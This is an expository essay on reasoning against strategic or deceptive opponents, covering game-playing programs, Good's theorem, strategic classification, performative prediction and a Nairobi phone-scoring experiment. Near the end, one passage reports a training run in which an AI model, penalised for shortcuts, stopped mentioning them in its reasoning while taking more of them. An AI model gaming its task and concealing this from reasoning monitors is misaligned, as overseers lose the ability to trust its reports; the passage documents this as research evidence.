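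*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players can't see the whole board. To keep its calculations manageable, Obscuro leaves out positions that both players know to be irrelevant at a few levels of "I know that you know", which is not always sound in theory. It also limits its randomness by choosing among at most three moves, and by choosing at random only when it calculates that its strategy guarantees a result at least as good as its estimate before the turn.

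Other programs rely on training alone. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned an online war game by playing against itself. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) compare safe and unsafe methods in programs of this kind. They prove that a fixed penalty for leaving the blueprint limits how far the strategy can move, and that the limit is tighter when the blueprint is harder to exploit. But if the program applies the penalty only within a subgame and assumes the wrong beliefs there, its exploitability in the whole game can still rise by more than the theorem allows.

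In tests on small games, resolving helped most when the blueprint was weak, but seemed to make the strongest blueprints slightly worse in two of the three games. In large games, unsafe methods often won by more than resolving did, and both did better than the single-step method used in Ataraxos. But the opponents in the large games were blueprints from separate training runs, which used the same amount of extra time for further general training. They weren't looking for weaknesses, and unsafe methods are most dangerous against opponents that look for them.

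### Good's theorem

The safe guesser acts as if the holder's decision to play told him nothing. This seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, which implies that an agent should never turn down free evidence. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule and then chooses the best action:

sum over observations of [P(observation) × best expected payoff given it] ≥ best expected payoff without looking

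Whatever she observes, she can still do what she would have done without looking. She does something else only if the evidence makes it seem better, so she expects to do at least as well on average.

The theorem is about the payoff she expects under her own probabilities, so it gives no protection if those probabilities are wrong. The guesser who always guesses heads expects to gain 0.19 per coin, however much he actually loses.

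It also assumes that looking doesn't change what she is looking at or how anyone else behaves. That is a safe assumption about the weather, but other people may respond to her being informed. Suppose Nora and Leo are considering a joint venture that depends on the summer, which is equally likely to be wet or dry. In a wet summer, Nora would earn 4 and Leo would lose 2. In a dry one, Nora would lose 2 and Leo would earn 4. If either refuses, both get nothing.

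| What Nora knows | What Leo believes about her | What happens | Nora's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the summer | She knows nothing | Both agree | 1 |
| Whether it will be wet | She knows nothing | Leo agrees, and Nora agrees if it will be wet | 2 |
| Whether it will be wet | She knows | Leo refuses | 0 |

If Leo knows that Nora has seen a perfect forecast, he can infer that she would agree only when he is going to lose. She therefore loses the venture because she saw the forecast, even though it was free. She can't fix this by promising to ignore it, because she would want to break the promise if the summer was going to be dry. She would do better not to look at the forecast and to prove to Leo that she hadn't seen it.

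Free information can't hurt her like this in a zero-sum game, because she can ignore it and still guarantee herself as much as before, even if her opponent knows she has it. She therefore needs a different reason to disregard evidence in such a game, usually that she doesn't know how her opponent produced it.

### Refusing to consider evidence

Courts keep a lot of relevant evidence from juries, and careful investors ignore much of what promoters say about a company. The argument for doing so is that people in a conflict choose which facts to present. If a juror hears something only because a lawyer expected it to mislead her, taking it at face value will tend to make her less accurate, while ignoring it does no harm. A court or an investor can rely instead on evidence that is hard to manipulate, or that comes from people who can be punished for misleading.

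The opposing view is that a rational observer should use all her evidence, including the fact that someone chose to show it to her. An invented example shows how far apart these views are. An investor thinks a company has a 40 percent chance of doing well. Buying its shares gains her 1 if it does well and loses her 1 if it doesn't. A promoter tells her an impressive and true story about the company.

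Suppose she believes that promoters can find such a story for 80 percent of good companies and 40 percent of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the story raises the probability that the company is good to 57 percent, and she buys. If she is right, buying on such stories earns her an average of 0.08 per company, counting those with no story. But if promoters can find a story for any company, the story is no evidence, and she loses an average of 0.20 per company.

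She should therefore ignore the story unless she is more than 71 percent sure that her view of promoters is right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer if she averages the likelihoods over the two kinds of promoter, as the Monty Hall contestant did with the hosts. So someone who uses all her evidence will often make the same choice as someone who ignores what others tell her.

The two approaches differ when she has no sensible way to put a probability on the promoter's methods. A rule that excludes promoters' stories is then a crude safeguard against her own mistakes, which an ideal reasoner wouldn't need. It can also discourage people from producing misleading evidence. But it excludes honest stories too, and gives honest promoters no reason to look for good ones.

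### A bet with two possible motives

The online essay *Bets and updating* poses a puzzle that is hard for both approaches. You think two candidates each have an even chance of winning tomorrow's election. Someone offers you a bet that pays you $20 if the first wins and costs you $10 if the second wins. At those odds, the bet is worth $5 on average.

The offer comes from one of two superintelligences, Omega or Omicron. Both can predict the election and how you will respond. Omega mainly wants your money, and Omicron mainly wants you to be wrong about who will win.

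If you would accept the bet, Omega will offer it to you when the second candidate is going to win. If you would refuse and conclude that the second candidate will probably win, Omicron will offer it when the first is going to win. So it seems you should refuse the bet and keep your probabilities at 50 percent, even though the bet looks good at those probabilities.

A reply to the essay points out that this situation never arises if the two can predict a person well enough. Neither can gain anything from someone who won't bet or change her mind, so neither will approach her. If an offer comes anyway, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what she should believe, as with the breakfast that nobody was expected to order.

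Using all the evidence can also work, provided you can toss a coin whose result Omega and Omicron can't predict. Suppose that you are equally likely to face either one and that this is the only bet they can offer. In one equilibrium, Omega offers it whenever the second candidate will win, and Omicron offers it half the time when the first will win. An offer is then twice as likely if the second candidate will win, so your probability for the first falls to 1/3. This makes the bet fair, so you are willing to accept some of the time. You accept just often enough that Omicron's expected loss of money equals its gain from misleading you.

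In this equilibrium your beliefs are right on average, but you make no more money than if you refused every bet. To find the equilibrium, you need to know how common each motive is and how much Omicron would pay to mislead you. If you don't know these things, excluding the offer is the sensible choice, since it loses you no money.

Another reply says that bookmakers let well-informed customers bet only small amounts, then adjust their odds in response. This gets them the information cheaply, but it works only because those customers want to make money. A bettor like Omicron would willingly lose a small stake to move the odds the wrong way.

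### Testing for friends and enemies

An observer who doesn't know whether she faces a friend or an enemy may be able to find out. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) proposes checking whether the environment reacts to her private strategy, the rule by which she chooses, and not just to her choices.

Their example uses a machine with two arms. In each round, the machine secretly places a reward behind one arm, and the player gets it if she pulls that one. She plays 1,000 rounds by tossing a coin, then another 1,000 in which she pulls the first arm 500 times and the second arm 500 times. She pulls each arm about equally often both times, but only in the second run is she predictable. Ortega and Legg model the machine's choice as follows:

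P(reward behind an arm) ∝ machine's usual probability for that arm × exp(β × player's probability of pulling it)

If β is zero, the machine is indifferent to her strategy. If β is positive, the machine tends to put the reward where she is likely to look, and if β is negative, it tends to avoid those places. The size of β measures how strongly it reacts. With usual probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives these average rewards:

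| Machine | β | Reward when she tosses a coin | Reward when she is predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Hostile | −1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Very hostile | −2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The coin tosses alone reveal nothing about the machine, because it can't exploit or help someone who is equally likely to pull either arm, so she has to compare the two runs. She only needs to know how well she did in each, not what the machine wants. From then on, she should play predictably if the machine is a friend and randomly if it is an enemy.

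But she has to make herself vulnerable to run the test. An enemy that could foresee the test might also behave well until it was over, like the hostile informant who tells the truth at first. And an enemy that can't work out her strategy will look indifferent until it can. So passing the test is better evidence of how the machine has reacted so far than of how it will react when more is at stake.

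### Noticing a cleverer opponent

An observer may also face an opponent more sophisticated than any she has considered. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a 12-round game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of a sum of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, neither gets anything.

The receiver thinks there are two kinds of sender. Some are greedy but simple, and will offer more if she rejects their low offers. Others make offers at random, so rejecting an offer achieves nothing and she should accept whatever they offer. A more sophisticated sender can predict how she reasons. He opens with a generous offer, which a greedy sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts his offers sharply. She concludes that he is random and accepts them all.

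Bayes' rule doesn't correct her mistake, because a random sender is as likely to produce one series of 12 offers as any other. More generally, the rule only compares the hypotheses on her list with each other, so if the truth isn't on the list, she will become confident in whichever wrong hypothesis fits best.

Alon and colleagues therefore have the receiver separately check whether any of her hypotheses fits well enough. For each kind of sender she knows about, she simulates 200 series of offers and checks whether the real series is about as repetitive as the simulated ones. She measures repetitiveness by how much a standard file-compression program can shrink a series. She also checks whether her total earnings are within the range she would expect.

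If no known kind of sender passes both checks, she concludes that the sender is outside her model, though she can't tell what it is. In this game she then rejects every further offer. This hurts them both, but it gives a sender who can foresee it a reason to treat her better. In a zero-sum game, she would instead switch to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, as the guesser does when he guesses heads a quarter of the time.

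The sender in the simulations knew how the checks worked and adapted to them. He still pretended to be random, but he had to vary his offers and make some generous ones, which reduced his earnings. With one setting of the checks, the ratio of his earnings to hers fell by more than 40 percent. Against a sender who was willing to keep only a small share, the best settings raised her average earnings from 0.1 to 0.2 per round. A sender who insisted on keeping at least half usually triggered the punishment early, which left both of them worse off.

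The checks also produced many false alarms. Strict settings almost always flagged senders who really were random, and even the most lenient settings reduced her average earnings from such senders from 0.5 to about 0.4. No setting was best against every sender, and she can't tune the checks for a kind of deceiver she has never met. An opponent who imitates a harmless type perfectly will also escape detection, although he then earns no more than that type would have.

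### The cost of trusting nobody

Someone who can't tell friends from enemies may treat everybody as a possible enemy. She might stop listening to others, get rid of anyone who seems disloyal, or act unpredictably so that nobody can plan around her. These can all be reasonable responses to a capable opponent, even if they look irrational to people who don't know about the opponent. But they also affect people other than the opponent.

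With the two-armed machines, a player who always tosses a coin gets 0.50 per round from every machine. That is 0.22 more than she would otherwise get from the hostile machine and 0.22 less than from the friendly one, so tossing a coin is better only if hostile machines are more common than friendly ones. If the hostile machines are the very hostile kind, she gains 0.37 against them and should toss a coin unless at least 63 percent of machines are friendly. The right amount of distrust therefore depends on both how common hostile opponents are and how much damage they can do.

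Removing suspects is harder to justify when enemies are rare. Suppose one employee in a hundred is a spy, and an investigation flags 90 percent of spies and 10 percent of everyone else. Of every 12 people it flags, 11 are innocent. If the organisation dismisses everyone flagged, it removes most of the spies and a tenth of its loyal staff. The loyal staff who remain have learned that an innocent action can look suspicious, so they may become more guarded, which makes them harder to tell apart from the remaining spies.

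People usually lose less by checking others' claims than by refusing to deal with them. A buyer who distrusts used-car dealers can pay a mechanic to inspect the car. This works only if the dealer hasn't also paid the mechanic, and a buyer who suspects that will want someone to vouch for the mechanic too. Distrust leads to greater losses when an opponent could have corrupted every source a person might use to check the others.

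Ignoring everyone can also sustain itself. If a general disregards all reports from his spies, the honest ones have no reason to take risks to get him good information, and the reports may become as worthless as he assumed. This is like the babbling equilibrium between the finance director and the department head. The general could find out which spies are reliable by comparing their reports with what happens later, but only if he keeps reading them.

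## When measuring behaviour changes it

Suppose a lender finds that customers who make a lot of phone calls usually repay their loans, so it starts lending more to people who make more calls. Customers hear about this and call their friends more often before they apply. The number of calls then becomes a worse guide to who will repay than it was in the lender's records, which come from a time when calls didn't affect anyone's loan. This happens even though most customers intend to repay and would be glad for the lender to know it, because they also want a bigger loan.

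Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives examples from governments that decide who is poor enough for help. After a census asked about flat-screen televisions, people underreported owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey, to seem less wealthy. In Colombia, local officials learned the rule for a welfare programme, and the resulting manipulation came to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

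### Higher stakes, weaker evidence

A simple model shows how much the evidence weakens. Let n be the number of calls an applicant would make anyway, which is what the lender wants to know because it goes with repayment. Let g be her skill at gaming the measure, and x the number of calls the lender sees. All three are measured from the average, so g is negative for someone who is worse than average at gaming. Assume that n and g are unrelated and that each has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. Then:

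x = n + k × g

The number k is the amount of gaming, and it rises with the stakes. The variance of x is 1 + k², and only 1 of that comes from n. The lender's best estimate is therefore:

estimate of n = x / (1 + k²)

This is exact if n and g follow bell curves, and otherwise it is the best estimate proportional to x. The lender should estimate n as x when there is no gaming, half of x when k = 1, and a fifth of x when k = 2. For an applicant whose calls are 2 units above average, those estimates are 2, 1 and 0.4.

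The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this muddled information and showed in 2019 that higher stakes can make behaviour less informative in equilibrium. A score may therefore work well for one small lender but fail when every bank adopts it, because a good score is then worth more to applicants.

Gaming makes the lender's predictions less accurate because some applicants are better at it than others. If everyone were equally good at it, everyone would add the same number of calls and the lender could subtract them. Björkegren and colleagues point out that predictions would then be as accurate as before, though applicants might still waste a lot of effort. An applicant who stopped adding calls would get a lower score, because the lender would subtract the usual number from hers too.

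The effect of gaming also depends on who is good at it. In Spence's job market, schooling was informative because able workers found it easier. Similarly, if k is 1 and reliable borrowers tend to be better at gaming (a correlation of 0.5 between n and g), calls explain 75 percent of the variation in n, compared with 50 percent if n and g are unrelated. If unreliable borrowers tend to be better at it (a correlation of −0.5), calls explain only 25 percent.

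### A published rule and the people who adapt to it

*Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, describes yes-or-no decisions as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for whom to accept. The Contestant then changes the features the Jury looks at if being accepted is worth more to her than what she gives up to change them. The Jury tries to choose the rule that will sort people best after they have adapted to it.

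For example, suppose applicants' natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, anyone with 50 or more is qualified, and passing is worth the effort of adding up to 10 points. If the Jury sets the pass mark at 50, everyone with a natural score of at least 40 will pass. If it sets the mark at 60, only qualified people will pass, and the Jury will make no mistakes.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) also notes that this accuracy places a burden on some qualified people. If nobody gamed the test, the Jury could have recognised that people with natural scores between 50 and 60 are qualified. Now these people must add 5 points on average to prove that they are.

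The higher pass mark works only because everyone can add the same number of points. Suppose instead that half the applicants can add 20 points, the other half can't add any, and the Jury can't tell them apart.

| Pass mark | Mistakes if everyone can add 10 points | Mistakes if half can add 20 and half can add none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% of applicants are unqualified and pass | 10% are unqualified and pass |
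| 60 | None | 5% are unqualified and pass, 5% are qualified and fail |
| 70 | 10% are qualified and fail | 10% are qualified and fail |

The average applicant can add 10 points in both columns. But when applicants differ in skill, the Jury misjudges a tenth of them wherever it sets the mark between 50 and 70. Moving the mark within that range changes only which applicants it misjudges.

Real rules usually combine many features. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding the best rule is then NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. For some natural kinds of cost, however, they showed how the Jury can get as close as it likes to the best possible result, even if it must learn who is qualified from a sample of past cases.

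### Retraining on behaviour that keeps changing

Organisations often wait until a rule starts to fail, then fit a new one to the latest data, rather than trying to predict how people will adapt. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, studies this practice for any prediction that affects the data it is about. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of this setting. A rule is stable if it is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

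The more weight the lender's rule gives to calls, the more people game them, which changes the lender's data. Suppose each extra call raises an applicant's score by a weight w. She adds calls until the next one would take more effort than it is worth. If the effort per extra call rises steadily, the number she adds is proportional to w, and we can write k = stakes × w.

With stakes of 2, the stable weight is 0.5. That weight makes k equal to 1, and when k = 1, the correct weight on behaviour is exactly 0.5.

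Retraining does not always find the stable weight. Suppose the lender starts by taking calls at face value and refits the weight after each round. With stakes of 0.625, the weight goes from 1 to 0.72, 0.83, 0.79 and 0.81, and settles at 0.8. With stakes of 10, it goes from 1 to 0.01, then 0.99, then 0.01 again. When the lender trusts calls, people game them so heavily that it stops trusting them. People then stop gaming, and the latest data make calls look trustworthy again. A weight of 0.2 would be stable, but retraining never reaches it. In this model, retraining settles if the stakes are below 2 and can swing forever if they are higher.

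Perdomo and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind, which *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) restates. Retraining converges to a unique stable rule if:

sensitivity of the data < curvature of the loss / smoothness constant of the loss

The sensitivity is the most the data can shift when the rule changes by one unit. The curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the rule moves away from the best one for given data. The smoothness constant limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Roughly, people must react weakly enough that each new rule is closer to the stable one than the previous one was.

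Retraining can still find something useful when a model strongly influences what it predicts. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that what the model predicts has at least a small component that the model doesn't affect, such as the intrinsic quality of a product. With a suitable penalty on large weights, retraining then converges to the direction of that component, however strong the model's influence is. The direction gives the relative weights of the features but not the overall size of those weights, which the lender with only one measure needs to know.

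*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues, simulates retraining with three behaviours, the most informative of which is also the easiest to game. A standard regression had an average squared error of 0.25 on the old data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215, and it was still swinging after 1,000 rounds, even though each rule had looked accurate on the data used to fit it.

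A rule that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of 7.3 on the old data and 6.9 once people responded. The standard rule did far worse than treating everyone as average, which requires no information about individuals and would have given an error of about 10.

### Giving data less weight than they deserve

Even a stable rule isn't the best the lender can do. At a stable weight, it makes the best use of the calls it sees, but it doesn't allow for how its weight changes those calls. With stakes s and weight w, its average squared error is:

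(1 − w)² + s² × w⁴

The first term is the error from giving too little weight to people's natural behaviour, and the second is the error from rewarding skill at gaming. The weight that minimises their sum is lower than the stable weight. In the table, an error of 1 is the error the lender would have if it ignored calls.

| Stakes | Error if it takes calls at face value | Stable weight | Error | Best weight to commit to | Error |
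|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.77 |

Frankel and Kartik have also made the general case for underweighting data in this way, but the policy is hard to keep to. With stakes of 2 and a weight of 0.42, people game less and k falls to 0.84, so the most accurate weight for the calls rises to 0.59. Once applicants have made their calls, the lender could cut its error from 0.46 to 0.41 by switching to that weight. But if applicants expect the switch, they will game more and the lender's error will return to 0.5. The lender therefore needs a way to commit itself, such as a published formula it is legally required to follow. An analyst who refits the rule to the latest data, as analysts normally do, would undo the commitment without noticing.

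The extra gain from commitment is small in this example. Most of the improvement comes from expecting any gaming at all.

### Keeping the rule secret

People can't easily game a rule they don't know, so many companies hide theirs. But applicants learn about secret rules from experience and from each other, and using a rule can reveal it. In Chile, stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how the inspections worked and get around them. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a fraudster who spent months working out a digital lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 from the lender in a day.

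Secrecy can also make honest people adapt to the wrong rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) considers a Jury that hides its rule but assumes people will respond roughly as if they knew it. Small errors in people's guesses can then greatly increase the Jury's errors.

The example with a pass mark of 60 shows why. Everyone can still add 10 points, but now they have to guess the mark. If they guess 59, qualified people with natural scores between 50 and 59 raise them to exactly 59 and fail. Those between 59 and 60 do nothing because they think they already pass, so they fail too. The Jury therefore rejects a fifth of all qualified applicants because they guessed one point too low. It would have made no mistakes if it had published the mark. If people guess 61 instead, the only qualified people who fail are those between 50 and 51, because they think they can't reach the mark.

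Secrecy also conflicts with the demand that people know how others judge them. For instance, European data protection law requires organisations to provide meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

### Using behaviour that is expensive to alter

A lender can also look for things that people can't easily change. People can change most behaviour with some effort or expense, so banning some measures and trusting the rest completely is too simple. The measures that are hardest to change may be poor evidence of what the lender wants to know.

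A change in behaviour isn't always harmful. If students respond to an exam by studying, they learn something, and the exam may still measure what they know. Gaming is a problem when people change their scores without changing the trait being measured.

What an agent says is often easier to change than what it does, as an accident at Google illustrates. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a small training run with a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without properly doing the task. The penalty accidentally also reached the reasoning that the AI model writes out before it answers. Talk of shortcuts in that reasoning fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26 percent more common, according to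 passages from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought that it was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

### Scoring people by how they use their phones

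Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment in Nairobi to test a rule that accounts for people gaming it. At the time, 27 percent of Kenyan adults owed money on a digital loan, which lenders often grant based on how applicants use their phones. The researchers built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, and 1,557 people installed it. Financial regulations barred the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them.

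In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so those weeks showed how they naturally used their phones. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Their responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. If changing a behaviour by x costs cx²/2 cents, a payment of one cent per action changes it by 1/c.

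| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

People who described themselves as good with technology found gaming 9 percent easier than others. But most of the variation had no visible cause, and someone at the 90th percentile of gaming skill found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Behaviours that were easy to change on average also varied more between people when the app paid for them. Texts were therefore a poor measure for the same reason as calls in the lender's model.

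Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard rule, which used the features that best predicted the trait in the weeks without incentives, or a robust rule, which accounted for gaming. For income, both rules rewarded making calls and penalised sending texts. The standard rule deducted 0.4 cents per text, while the robust rule deducted 0.1 cents, plus another 0.1 if the text was sent in the evening. Some participants knew only which trait the app was predicting. Others saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

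The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the payments across all the traits the app tried to guess.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour, no incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule is slightly worse than the standard rule when nobody games it, but clearly better when everyone knows the formula. Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. The published robust rule had an error 9.3 percent higher than the secret standard rule, so switching rules removed 59 percent of the error that publication added. That 59 percent is quite uncertain, with a standard error of almost 19 percentage points.

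Secrecy worked fairly well here, at least for a few weeks. People who didn't know the formula changed the rewarded behaviours in the wrong direction more often than in the right one. But the researchers made sure nobody faced a secret rule after seeing the published one for the same trait, and real borrowers have longer to learn and more to gain.

The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about the value of phone data. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income, so even a rule that nobody gamed could do little better than paying everyone the same. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

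The robust rule depends on knowing how hard each behaviour is to change, which took weeks of paid trials to measure. The paper's online appendix (2026) tests a cheaper method, asking people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. Their answers implied that making calls was less than one and a half times as hard to change as sending texts, whereas the trials found it was nearly fourteen times as hard. In the researchers' model, a published income rule based on these answers still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved using the trial measurements, but a similar rule for intelligence achieved none.
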